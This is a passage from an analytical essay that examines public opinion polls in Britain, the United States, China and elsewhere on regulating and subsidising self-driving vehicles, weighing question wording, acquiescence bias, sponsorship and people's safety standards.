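The British figure of 73 per cent is not directly comparable with YouGov's American figure of 71 per cent, because the British statement was about who should regulate, not whether the rules should be stricter. The British survey also took place before Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Forty-one per cent of its respondents agreed that the technology companies that understand the vehicles should regulate them, and about three-quarters of those people also wanted national governments to do so.

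Better evidence for strict oversight comes from questions that named a specific power. Tennant and colleagues asked 992 of their British respondents what should happen after a self-driving vehicle is in a collision:

- 92 per cent agreed that investigators must have all the data.
- 82 per cent wanted to keep the vehicle off the road until an investigation had finished.
- 69 per cent agreed that an independent regulator should have the authority to ban every vehicle of the same type during the investigation. Only 8 per cent disagreed.

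The question did not specify how serious the collision was. Waymo reports more than two collisions a day in California, including minor contact, so a regulator that used such a power after every collision would keep the whole fleet parked permanently. Respondents were probably imagining a serious crash, and might have answered differently about a minor one.

When asked to choose between two policies, 68 per cent of them preferred making companies publish full details of how their AI systems work, and 12 per cent preferred letting companies keep the details private. A choice between two options is better evidence of a preference than agreement with a single statement.

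In Britain, 73 per cent of respondents wanted national regulation, but 57 per cent had little or no confidence in national governments to make decisions about introducing and regulating self-driving vehicles. So at least 30 per cent (73 + 57 − 100) wanted national regulation but doubted that the government would do it well. In the United States, 65 per cent wanted federal regulation and 58 per cent had little or no confidence in the federal government, so the overlap was at least 23 per cent.

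In Britain, 51 per cent of people had medium or high confidence in the companies developing the technology, compared with 43 per cent for national governments and 26 per cent for the public. But 40 per cent said they did not trust the companies to make sure the vehicles are safe, while 25 per cent did. Some respondents may believe that companies understand the technology best but still expect them to cut corners on safety.

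In Britain, 66 per cent of respondents thought that self-driving vehicles should be introduced only if a clear majority of the public supported them. This view was only slightly less common among people who favoured developing the technology (a correlation of −0.16). People who expected the vehicles never to work on public roads, however, were much more likely to oppose development (−0.66).

The survey is now five years old, and recent British polls have focused on robotaxis. BMG Research questioned 1,540 people in March 2026. *Britons ‘cautious but curious’ about driverless taxis*, in Highways News, reports that a clear majority wanted government and regulators to act before the services expand, but gives no percentage. Seventy per cent wanted robotaxis to be fully accessible to disabled people, with features such as wheelchair ramps, and 42 per cent opposed flexible, surge-style pricing,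 while 18 per cent supported it.

These results suggest that people want rules on the terms of the service as well as on crash safety. That demand seems limited, since only 42 per cent opposed surge pricing. A third of BMG's respondents said they knew nothing about robotaxis, and many people have no opinion on less familiar questions. Opinium's *Public attitudes to driverless cars* (2026), a poll for the launch of the Institute for Driverless Transport, found that 41 per cent would restrict operators to companies from the UK or allied countries, but 35 per cent did not know.

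### Public money

Polls about research grants, tax credits or subsidised fares for self-driving vehicles are hard to find in either country. None of the 21 published questions on driverless cars in YouGov's May poll concerns public spending, though they cover topics from traffic congestion to tipping. Several surveys in both countries have found support for regulation using differently worded questions, so that support is much better established than support for subsidies.

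In the *Driverless Futures?* surveys, respondents moved a slider to show whether they wanted the government to spend more on private motor transport or more on public transport. This question came before the questionnaire turned to self-driving vehicles, and it does not measure support for subsidising them. British respondents strongly preferred public transport, though Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that some may have chosen it because it seemed the more respectable answer.

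A person who wants more money for public transport might welcome self-driving buses or see self-driving vehicles as a waste of money needed for trains. In the written answers, one British respondent wanted the technology for "public sector vehicles" but not private ones, while another wanted the money spent on making existing trains and buses more affordable.

Other answers suggest that subsidies for self-driving buses would be easier to defend in Britain than subsidies for robotaxis. Buses and small delivery pods were the only two of seven possible uses of self-driving technology that a majority considered useful for society. More people considered self-driving taxis not useful than useful. Over 70 per cent thought that the companies developing the vehicles would benefit most from them, and only 13 per cent thought that poorer people would benefit more than richer people. The comparison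 between subsidies is an inference, however, and British opinion on either could turn out differently if a pollster asked.

The only direct evidence on public investment is American. Batur and Pendyala used a survey from February and March 2026 that asked 8,567 adults how far they agreed with six statements about self-driving vehicles and AI in transportation. Roughly one in five somewhat or strongly agreed with the statement on public investment. This question format tends to inflate agreement, which strengthens the evidence that support is low. However, the other four in five may include many people with no firm view, so the result does not show that most Americans oppose spending public money.

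It is also not entirely clear what respondents were supporting. Batur and Pendyala say in one place that the statement concerned public investment in infrastructure for autonomous vehicles, and in another that it concerned public investment in the use of AI in transportation. Neither description mentions a cost, a research programme or cheaper fares. Support among Americans might be higher for a free service for disabled people, for instance, or lower for a tax break for Waymo.

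Experience made a large difference. The 7 per cent of respondents who had ridden in a self-driving car were roughly three times as likely as the others to support public investment. If *s* is the percentage of non-riders in favour, the overall result of about 20 per cent implies:

(0.07 × 3*s*) + (0.93 × *s*) = 20

About 53 per cent of American robotaxi riders support public investment in self-driving vehicles, compared with about 18 per cent of non-riders. A survey of robotaxi users alone would therefore have found a narrow majority in favour, although support among the American public as a whole is far below half.

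This affects the comparison with Wuhan, where 60 per cent of Cai and Wang's respondents had ridden in an Apollo Go car. If the American sample had contained the same proportion of riders, with the same views as the actual American riders, support would have been about 39 per cent, half the 78 per cent that Cai and Wang found. The larger share of riders in the Wuhan sample could therefore explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. The rest could come from the different questions, the youth of the Wuhan sample or real differences between the two publics.

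Americans who had never ridden in a self-driving car were just as likely as riders to want communities to have a say and to want to be able to take manual control. Batur and Pendyala found that the large differences between the two groups were in trust and support for investment. Similarly, people in Wuhan who trusted robotaxis tended to favour government funding, but trust was not associated with the complaint that oversight was too weak.

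The two countries' publics may be more alike in how their opinions relate to one another than in how many people hold each opinion. Where most people trust the vehicles, as in the Wuhan sample, majorities can favour both public funding and stricter oversight, but where few do, a majority favours only the oversight. If only about 20 per cent of Americans support public investment, no more than about 20 per cent can want both that and more regulation, compared with at least 55 per cent of the Wuhan sample.

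## Whether the answers show real preferences

The figures from Wuhan could be accurate and still not show that people there want both subsidy and stricter oversight. Some respondents agree with almost any statement, the statements on funding and oversight did not mention cost, and many people may have had no view on either subject before the survey. If all of this is true, the questions produced the majority for "both", and a government that relied on it might find little support once it stated the cost.

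### The tendency to agree

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, can produce majorities that contradict each other. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser report that about 60 per cent of one random group of Americans agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, while about 57 per cent of another group agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. Presumably, at least one person in six (60 + 57 − 100 = 17 per cent) would have agreed with whichever statement they were given.

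Subsidies and strict rules are compatible, so majority support for both is less suspicious than majority support for two opposites would be. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, could still have produced both majorities if its effect were large enough. In a 2010 review of research on questionnaire design, Jon Krosnick and Stanley Presser put the average effect at about ten percentage points. Subtracting ten points from each of the Wuhan majorities, for funding and for stronger oversight, would still leave both at about two-thirds.

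When a survey uses one scale for several statements, its results also limit how many respondents could be agreeing with everything out of habit. In Batur and Pendyala's American survey, 74 per cent agreed that communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation, but only about 20 per cent agreed with public investment. Anyone who agreed with everything must be among that 20 per cent. Even if all of them agreed out of habit, about two-thirds of the other respondents (54 of every 80) wanted communities to have a say.

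The Wuhan result holds up less well under the same test. Only 36 per cent there said they would keep riding often at taxi fares, so habitual agreers could make up at most 36 per cent of the sample. Funding and stronger oversight would each still have majority support among everyone else. But the minimum share of the whole sample holding both views would drop from 55 per cent to 18 per cent (54.7 − 36.4). This is a worst case, and a third of the sample is unlikely to have agreed with everything. However, the calculation leaves out people who lean towards agreement only when they are unsure.

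Acquiescence therefore casts more doubt on how many people hold both opinions than on whether a majority holds each one. It has little effect on YouGov's American result on regulation, which did not depend on people agreeing with a statement.

### Policies without a price

Support for a policy can fall a great deal when people hear what it would cost. In May, WBUR (2026) reported a poll on a proposal to cut the Massachusetts income tax from 5 to 4 per cent. Most potential voters supported it at first, but support fell to 40 per cent after they heard critics' concerns that it would shrink the state budget and mostly benefit the wealthiest residents. Because the critics also objected to who would benefit, the poll doesn't isolate the effect of cost. It does show that majority support can be weak when people have heard only a policy's benefits.

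The Wuhan statement on funding did not tell respondents who would pay, and nobody knows how far agreement would fall from 78 per cent if they were told.

Stricter rules also have drawbacks, but they are harder to see. Companies bear the initial expense, and passengers may later face higher fares or a longer wait for the service. If the vehicles turn out to be safer than human drivers, delay also means more injuries. Respondents can reasonably think that most of this will fall on other people, whereas subsidies are funded by taxpayers like them. Leaving costs out of the question therefore probably inflates support for subsidies more than support for rules.

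### Opinions formed on the spot

People will give opinions on things they know nothing about. In a study published in 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third took a position on it.

In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 81 per cent of respondents knew that companies offer rides in self-driving vehicles. Far fewer have been in one, and probably even fewer know the rules for them. A Massachusetts poll for the AI company Anthropic gives some idea of how people answer questions about rules they know little about. *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (MassINC Polling Group, 2026) reports that 81 per cent of voters had heard little or nothing about state lawmakers' efforts to write safety rules for powerful AI systems, yet at least 77 per cent supported each of nine provisions.

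Some questions about self-driving vehicles require expertise that hardly any respondent has. The campaign group SAVE-US (Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States) found that 68 per cent of respondents would require the vehicles to use both cameras and lidar, which senses objects with lasers. It reported the figure in its launch announcement, *Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere*. Few voters can have compared the two sensors, so respondents more likely took the question as a choice between more safety equipment and less.

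A fair number of people give no opinion when a survey makes that easy. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety (2026), an American campaign group, reported that 76 per cent of 2,023 adults would require a "vision test" for driverless cars, rising to 92 per cent among those with a stated position. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that about 83 per cent had a position, so some 17 per cent had none and only about 7 per cent were opposed. The GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) found that 29 per cent of respondents neither supported nor opposed robotaxis in London. People without a position are too few to overturn the majority for a vision test, but in London they could decide which side has a majority.

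National answers have also been fairly steady. An earlier Advocates poll, which Smart Cities Dive reported in 2023, found 72 per cent in favour of vision tests, and 64 per cent said minimum government safety requirements could ease their concerns. Three years later the second figure was 61 per cent. Steady totals are weaker evidence of real preferences than they seem, because random answers would also produce them. Philip Converse showed this in 1964 using repeated interviews with the same Americans over several years. On a typical policy question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side twice, compared with the 10 expected by chance. Pollsters would have to question the same people again to find out how firm their views on self-driving vehicles are.

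Waymo argues that the opposition found in polls reflects a lack of experience with self-driving vehicles. Its spokesman Ethan Teicher told MASSterList, a Massachusetts politics newsletter, that opposition "completely flips when people can access the technology". Consistent with this, support in San Francisco for allowing driverless passenger services rose from 44 per cent in September 2023 to 67 per cent in July 2025, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), a poll by a local political group sympathetic to the vehicles. The two polls do not show whether people changed their minds because they rode in the cars or just because they saw them every day without much going wrong.

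A newly formed opinion can still reflect a real preference. Someone who dislikes the idea of an empty driver's seat can want more collision reporting without having studied it. In the February survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), only about 6 per cent were unsure how comfortable they would feel in a driverless car or did not answer. The wariness looks settled, even if people form their views on particular rules only when asked. There is less reason to think that people have a settled view on subsidies, which the public debate rarely mentions.

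### Who pays for the poll

Many of the detailed American polls on regulating self-driving vehicles come from groups that want more regulation. SAVE-US launched with a list of reforms and a national poll on those reforms. In the poll, 88 per cent of respondents supported compulsory reporting of all crashes, 77 per cent supported fines when the technology malfunctions and 70 per cent supported holding manufacturers liable when their systems cause crashes.

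The group's Texas poll of June 2026 had similar results. In Austin, Dallas and Houston, 80 to 83 per cent wanted companies to report all collisions and 72 to 79 per cent wanted mandatory fines, according to FOX 4. Between 60 and 73 per cent wanted Texas to revoke Tesla's authorisation until the company could show that its robotaxis were safe. That condition makes it hard to say no, because opposing the revocation sounds like accepting unsafe cars.

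FOX 4 reported in its headline that Texans support autonomous vehicles but want stronger safety standards, which would make them another public that wants both. The article gives no figure for support, but it reports that 36 per cent of people in Austin, 25 per cent in Dallas and 22 per cent in Houston consider the vehicles safe. It also omits the sample size and the exact questions, so the poll is weak evidence that Texans support the vehicles.

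Some respondents may have supported rules that already existed, such as the federal reporting requirement that Cruise was fined for breaking in 2024. Someone who supports mandatory reporting might be content with the current system if they knew about it.

The phrase "vision test" in the Advocates polls itself encourages support. Most drivers have had to pass an eye test, so it seems fair to require one for self-driving vehicles. Asking "Should government set minimum performance standards for object detection?" would describe much the same policy but would probably leave more people undecided.

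Respondents to an Illinois poll gave their view of driverless taxis before and after hearing one side's case, in which they learned about four proposed safety reforms based on problems with Waymo's cars. ABATE of Illinois, a motorcyclists' group that was promoting two bills on driverless vehicles, paid for the poll of 503 likely voters in and around Chicago and in two counties near St Louis. Miller (2026) published the results in *ABATE, Teamsters release polls on driverless taxis*.

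| View of driverless taxis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 38% | 36% |
| Unfavourable | 50% | 54% |
| Of whom very unfavourable | 22% | 35% |

Hardly anyone changed sides after being given a list of Waymo's failures. The list mostly hardened people who were already against the taxis, since the "very unfavourable" group grew by 13 points while total opposition grew by 4. This is some evidence against the idea that people have no real views on the taxis. If most people had been making up their answers on the spot, the list should have moved more than 2 per cent out of the favourable group.

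Respondents also distinguished between the reforms. Seventy-three per cent wanted further independent testing after a failure such as passing stopped school buses, but only 58 per cent would let cities regulate the taxis.

The Teamsters, a union that represents lorry drivers, polled 600 likely voters across Illinois and found almost two-thirds against allowing any driverless vehicles on the road. In Massachusetts, a coalition of unions that includes a Teamsters branch found three-quarters of 500 voters opposed, MASSterList reported. Nationally, YouGov found only 51 per cent opposed to driverless taxis in their area. Another 18 per cent were unsure, and excluding them raises the share opposed to 62 per cent (51 ÷ 82). Much of the gap between the Illinois and YouGov results could therefore come from how each poll treated undecided people, rather than from a loaded question.

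The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, commissioned Morning Consult's *Autonomous Vehicle Survey Findings* (2024), an online survey of 215 adults in Washington, D.C. In the survey, 84 per cent wanted the city to encourage exploration of new technologies that could reduce collisions, but support fell to 42 per cent when the technology was self-driving vehicles. After respondents were told that most of the vehicles are electric and produce lower emissions, 67 per cent agreed that the city should allow research into deploying them as part of its climate commitments. The margin of error was 7 points, so the figures are imprecise, but they differ enough that a sponsor could cite whichever of the three supported its case.

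In *Democratic Voters Want to Accelerate Autonomous Vehicle Deployment* (RealClearPolicy, 2021), the same coalition claimed, based on an earlier poll of its own, that a "super-majority" of Democratic voters were ready for self-driving cars in their own communities. YouGov's 2026 poll found that 34 per cent of Democrats would allow driverless taxis in their area. The polls are five years apart and asked different questions. Support may have fallen, but the wording probably explains part of such a large gap.

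GrowSF is sympathetic to self-driving cars, but its poll question was fair. The full wording, which it published, offered two degrees of support and two of opposition and made no case for either. A *San Francisco Chronicle* poll, carried by Mass Transit, let respondents say they had mixed feelings. Of 1,077 registered voters, 42 per cent called self-driving cars a good thing, 18 per cent reacted negatively and 39 per cent had mixed feelings. Many people with mixed feelings would presumably still let the cars operate, so the Chronicle's 42 per cent and GrowSF's 67 per cent can both be right.

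In an older poll, from Elaine Chao's time as US transportation secretary (2017–2021), SurveyMonkey asked 2,586 people about automobile safety regulations in general. Only 47 per cent said the regulations "could be improved", and the company concluded that not many Americans wanted government interference. But someone can think the rules on seat belts and airbags are good enough and still want new ones for driverless cars.

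The industry polls tend to leave out the demand for regulation rather than contradict it. Morning Consult's memo for the Chamber of Progress has no result on stricter safety rules. Another Morning Consult survey, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited in older testimony to Congress, found three in five voters in favour of using the vehicles and a strong preference for federal standards. Sponsorship affects whether the public appears to welcome self-driving vehicles more than whether it appears to want them regulated.

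### An experiment that made people choose

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested what people prioritise when they cannot have everything. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policy packages whose features vary at random, so that researchers can measure how much each feature affects the choice. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare, and none on vehicles.

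Each proposal aimed either to protect people from harm by AI or to strengthen innovation. It was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and it applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its purpose was safety, roughly four times the effect of either of the other features.

The 12 points understate how often respondents chose safety over innovation when the two were paired directly. In about 43 per cent of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. The whole effect therefore comes from the other 57 per cent, which gives a gap of about 22 points (12.5 ÷ 0.57). When one proposal offered safety and the other innovation, respondents chose safety about 61 per cent of the time and innovation about 39 per cent.

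Respondents also rated every proposal separately from 1 to 7, much as people in Wuhan rated statements. Lundgren and Tallberg estimate that the least popular combination, innovation rules that firms write at national level, scored about 4.5 and the most popular about 4.8. Both are above the midpoint of 4, so a reader who saw only the ratings could conclude that the public supports safety rules and innovation rules alike. The sceptic is right that separate ratings conceal priorities that a choice reveals.

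The next table sets the two kinds of answer side by side for each country. The last column applies the calculation above.

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (average, 1–7) | Effect of safety over innovation | Approximate share choosing safety in a direct contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22 points | 69% |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21 points | 68% |
| United States | 5.40 | 17 points | 65% |
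| South Africa | 5.07 | 14 points | 62% |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9 points | 58% |
| India | 4.77 | 3 points | 53% |
| China | 5.59 | 1 point | 51% |

Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, but showed the weakest preference for safety when they had to choose. When the researchers weight the sample to match the population, the preference for safety falls just short of statistical significance in both China (*p* = 0.072) and India. Both results are significant without the weights.

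Chinese respondents rated all the proposals higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to a different way of using the scale. That is a reason for caution in comparing Wuhan's 78 per cent for public funding with the American 20 per cent. The near-even split in the Chinese choices is harder to interpret, because it could come from people who sincerely want both safety and innovation and value them equally, or from people who don't much mind which they get.

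About 39 per cent of respondents failed an attention check that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a question about news. Respondents also chose whichever proposal came first 56 per cent of the time, a bias almost as large as the preference for safety. Random ordering cancels out that bias, and the preference for safety was slightly stronger among people who passed the check. It therefore seems that the preference is real and that careless answers made it look weaker.

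The safety effect was similar for work, policing and warfare, between 12 and 14 points, and stronger among people who saw AI as risky. Since most Americans and Britons are wary of self-driving vehicles, safety would probably come first there too. But supporters promote these vehicles as a way to prevent crashes, so a respondent could choose innovation for the sake of safety. The experiment also didn't mention costs, and "strengthening innovation" is vaguer than a subsidy. Finally, people who pick safety over innovation show only which matters more to them, and may still want both.

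### Two questions that would tell us more

A better survey of self-driving vehicles would give each policy a cost and let people say they have no opinion. The sums below are only illustrative, and assume a British poll. A first question might read:

"The government has £200 million to use next year, about £7 for each household. Please rank these uses from best to worst, or say that you have no opinion."

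- Help companies to introduce self-driving vehicles.
- Pay for stricter inspection of self-driving vehicles.
- Cut taxes by about £7 per household.

Anyone who puts the tax cut last prefers both the subsidy and the inspections to having the money back. That is a much more demanding test than agreeing with two statements. A second question would add the possibility that oversight slows things down:

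"Which of these plans would you choose, if any?"

- £200 million for companies, with inspections staying as they are.
- £100 million for companies and £100 million for stricter inspections, with new services starting a year later.
- No new spending, and about £7 less tax per household.
- I have no opinion.

People who choose the second plan want promotion and oversight together and are willing to wait for them. The first plan would attract those who mainly want the vehicles soon. Pollsters should randomise the order of the answers, because many people pick whichever comes first. They could also give a random half of the sample the usual agree-or-disagree statements. If 78 per cent of that half supported a subsidy but only 30 per cent of the other half ranked it above a tax cut, most of the apparent support would have depended on not mentioning the subsidy's cost.

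## Reasons for wanting both promotion and regulation

A person who wants the government both to promote self-driving vehicles and to regulate them more strictly could have any of five reasons. They may welcome the vehicles only on certain conditions, or expect a machine to drive far more safely than a human. They may judge the vehicles differently as a passenger than as a pedestrian. They may distrust the companies, or they may simply want cheap rides. If the government relaxed its rules, people whose support depended on those rules would also turn against the subsidy, while people who wanted cheap rides would hardly change their view.

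### Acceptance on conditions

Conditional acceptance is support that holds only if certain safeguards are in place. Someone may see benefits in self-driving vehicles but also risks they can't check themselves, so they rely on rules to control the risks. For example, a resident who favours a new airport only if it closes at night wants both the airport and the curfew.

A poll in Toronto shows how much support can depend on having a human driver in the car. Waymo began testing there in October 2026 under an Ontario pilot programme and plans to carry passengers in 2028. In mid-November, Liaison Strategies polled 1,000 residents by automated calls to random phone numbers. Wilson (2026), in *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*, reported that 64 per cent supported tests with a human driver in the car. Only 36 per cent supported paid rides without one, and 51 per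 cent opposed them. At least 28 per cent (64 − 36) therefore supported the tests but not the driverless service.

Liaison also asked what should happen next:

- 35 per cent would keep testing with a driver and allow no public driverless rides.
- 30 per cent would try driverless rides in selected areas.
- 18 per cent would end testing altogether.
- 11 per cent would allow an ongoing paid service.

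Nearly two-thirds (65 per cent) chose to let Waymo continue within limits. The 30 per cent who would allow driverless rides, but only in selected areas, fit the idea of conditional acceptance well.

The 35 per cent who would keep the driver are harder to classify. A vehicle with a driver isn't driverless, so their "yes, with a driver" may amount to opposition. They would count as conditional supporters if good test results could persuade them to drop the requirement, but the published results don't cover that. In Toronto, 45 per cent expected driverless cars to make the streets more dangerous for people walking or cycling, while 19 per cent expected them to make the streets safer.

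People also sometimes ask for safeguards that they doubt will work. In the British survey by Tennant and colleagues, 81 per cent of drivers and 79 per cent of non-drivers wanted someone in the vehicle to be able to take over. But 69 per cent of all respondents worried that the people inside might not react fast enough, so at least 49 per cent held both views. An override could still help when a quick reaction isn't needed, such as when a car is stuck, but some respondents were probably expressing unease about giving up control rather than a considered condition for accepting the vehicles.

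### A high safety bar

Some people may want self-driving vehicles because they could prevent crashes, and may for the same reason reject any that are only slightly better than human drivers. These people could favour both strict rules that hold companies to a high standard and public money that helps companies meet it.

Tennant and colleagues asked how safe self-driving vehicles should be. Sixty-one per cent of British respondents wanted them either to be much safer than the safest human driver or never to cause a serious collision. Only 18 per cent said that matching the safety of an average driver would be enough or that how safe the vehicles were didn't matter.

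People with the most positive views of self-driving vehicles were more likely than others to set a high safety standard, even though such a standard could keep the vehicles off the road. Of the 861 people who set a low standard, 76 per cent were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a self-driving vehicle. Tennant and colleagues suggest that many in this group disliked the technology so much that they didn't engage with the question. People who demand very safe vehicles are therefore often interested in them.

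#### Putting a number on it

Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, estimated how much extra safety people want from self-driving vehicles. Interviewers approached people in parks, shopping malls and other public places in China and South Korea, and asked each person about either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. Participants rated risks such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, on a four-step scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". For each kind of vehicle, the researchers fitted a curve showing how acceptance fell as the harm became more frequent, and used it to find the death rate that half the participants would accept.

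| Deaths per million people per year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Half accept, human-driven vehicles | 10 | 2.1 |
| Half accept, self-driving vehicles | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Ratio between the two | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Actual road deaths at the time | 85 | 188 |

The ratios were similar at other levels of acceptance, and Liu and colleagues conclude that people want self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. For injuries, the average ratio was 4.0 in South Korea but only 2.4 in China. Only the Korean answers are a new test of the finding, because the Chinese ones came from a survey of 499 people already reported in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019).

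The last row of the table gives a reason not to read the answers as literal requirements. Half the Korean participants would accept at most about an eighth of their country's actual death rate, even for ordinary cars, yet Koreans use the roads every day. People put up with more risk in practice than they call acceptable in a survey, and they may do the same with self-driving vehicles.

Liu and colleagues then ran experiments to find out why people hold self-driving vehicles to a higher standard than human drivers. They asked 565 students in the two countries to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving system, each exactly as safe as the average driver. Students trusted the self-driving system less, by about one point on a ten-point scale, and found the risk of the trip less acceptable. Statistically, the lower trust accounted for the lower acceptance, but fear of the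 ride did not. Fear mattered more than trust, however, in whether the Korean students said they would take the ride.

The students answered all the questions in one sitting, so the analysis can't prove that distrust came first and caused the reluctance. It does suggest that people decide separately whether to allow a risk on the roads and whether to take it themselves. In another test, 120 young Koreans imagined a self-driving taxi five times as safe as a human driver. They were about as willing to ride in it as the earlier group had been to ride with the human (5.6 against 6.0 out of ten), although they were still more afraid. The sample was too small to show that the two groups were equally willing.

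#### Why the bar is so high

Americans also set a high safety standard for self-driving cars. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 people how safe a ride would have to be for them to accept it. Half were asked about a self-driving car and half about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11 per cent of those asked about a self-driving car would ride in one that had 10 per cent fewer accidents than average drivers.

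One reason is that most people think they drive unusually well. In one survey, the median respondent believed that 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the better people rated their own driving, the safer they wanted self-driving cars to be. In a second survey, of 896 people, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 per cent of American drivers, which suggests that many overrated their driving.

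People can want self-driving cars to meet a high safety standard without overrating their own driving, though. A few dangerous drivers push up the average crash rate, so most drivers can be safer than average. Suppose that 10 per cent of drivers cause half of all crashes. The other 90 per cent then crash at about 56 per cent of the average rate (0.5 ÷ 0.9). A self-driving car that is 10 per cent safer than average crashes at 90 per cent of the average rate, so switching to it would increase the risk for most of those drivers.

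Shariff and colleagues also found that people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than a human chauffeur, a preference that people's own driving skill can't explain. In a third study, the researchers told half of the 1,925 participants that people tend to overrate their own abilities. These participants rated their own driving 12 percentile points lower on average and relaxed their standard for human drivers, but their standard for self-driving cars did not change detectably.

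Enforcing such standards might lead to more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by RAND, an American research institute, that allowing the vehicles once they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. But the vehicles would save those lives only if people used them, and crashes in the meantime could discourage them.

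Standards may also depend on whom people compare the machine with. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) argues that researchers have concentrated on how risky people find the machines but neglected how risky they find the human drivers around them. The British survey provides slight evidence that this matters. When Tennant and colleagues showed 345 cyclists a picture of a residential street, 85 per cent said that drivers often pass too close in such places. Forty-five per cent said they would feel safer with a self-driving vehicle behind them than with a human driver, and 24 per cent disagreed. This response was much more favourable than the survey's responses to general questions about sharing the road.

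### The passenger and the pedestrian

One person can also want different things in different roles. As passengers, people want a car that protects them and a service that is cheap and available, but as pedestrians and voters they want the car to protect everyone. They might therefore support a subsidy when they think about riding and strict rules when they think about crossing the street.

The best-known evidence comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* in 2016. Its six online surveys asked 1,928 Americans about crashes in which a self-driving car must kill either pedestrians or its own passenger. Participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and did not necessarily represent the population.

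In the first survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian. In the third, participants imagined riding with another person, in some cases a family member. They still rated the sacrifice as moral, but their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised deaths was 19 on a scale up to 100, compared with 50 for one that always protected its passengers. In the fourth, people again gave the car that would sacrifice its passengers high marks for morality and were happy for others to have one, but were less keen to buy it themselves.

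This is a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each person is tempted not to. Someone equally likely to be any of the eleven people in the crash would have a ten in eleven chance of surviving if the car sacrificed its passenger, but only a one in eleven chance if it protected the passenger. Everyone in that position should want all cars to sacrifice the passenger. Someone who already knows they will be the passenger is better off if the car protects them.

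A law is the usual solution to such a dilemma because it stops people from benefiting from others' restraint without showing any themselves. But participants resisted one. In the fifth survey, average agreement with legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, even when the sacrifice would save ten people (95 per cent confidence interval of 33 to 46 out of 100). In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for a car that the government required to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could increase deaths overall by delaying the use of a safer technology.

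People reject a law that would enforce what they think is right, perhaps because approving of a sacrifice is different from allowing the state to compel it. Distrust of machines can't be the whole explanation, since participants were even less willing to enforce the sacrifice on human drivers than on software. Bonnefon and colleagues compare the case with compulsory vaccination, which some parents resist because they focus on the risk to their own child.

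The role people imagine themselves in also matters. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan. In Britain, 23 per cent would buy a car that saved its occupants, rising to 57 per cent when they imagined that a young relative would often be a passenger. The share who would buy a car that saved pedestrians rose from 23 to 50 per cent when they imagined that the relative would often be a pedestrian instead. Answers in Japan moved in the same directions.

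The study only partly confirmed the American results. When the question didn't involve a relative, most people in both countries wanted to buy much the same kind of car they thought everyone should have. In Britain the most popular choice was a car that saved the most lives, and in Japan it was one that saved pedestrians. A compulsory setting still put buyers off. In Britain, 74 per cent said at the start that they would probably buy a driverless car, but no more than about half would do so under any single compulsory setting.

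Selfishness alone doesn't explain that fall, because it also occurred when the compulsory setting protected the occupants. Some people may have wanted to choose for themselves. Others may have become warier once the survey described the three settings, which came only after the opening question. Takaguchi and colleagues did not ask what people thought of regulation, so they could not test that part of the American findings. They cite a survey of 580 people in China who, like the Americans, preferred to buy a car that protected its occupants.

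All these purchases were hypothetical. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) look back on the 2016 work and acknowledge that people today may not behave as real users of a future technology would. Tesla's first sales of the Cybercab in November 2026 make it possible to study actual buyers. The ethical question is also open. In *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, Bodenschatz (2025) proposes a common set of moral considerations for programming machines that face dilemmas involving their own users.

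The dilemma is an awkward explanation for wanting both promotion and regulation, because its best-known experiments found that people resisted a rule. But that rule was very unusual, since it might require a car to kill the person who bought it. Compulsory crash reports require nothing of the passenger, so someone could dislike that kind of rule and still strongly support crash reporting. The experiments still show that people's answers depend on the role a question puts them in.

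### Distrust of the companies

People may want regulation because they expect companies to put profit before safety. In the British survey, more people distrusted the developers on safety than trusted them, and 91 per cent said the companies must be able to explain what their vehicles do. One respondent wrote that "Companies lie about exhaust emissions" and expected similar behaviour wherever there was a profit to make.

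Many Britons wanted national regulation although they had little confidence in the government to do it well. They may have preferred a poor regulator to letting companies regulate themselves. They may also have wanted rules that leave little to the regulator's judgement, such as a duty to hand over all data after a crash.

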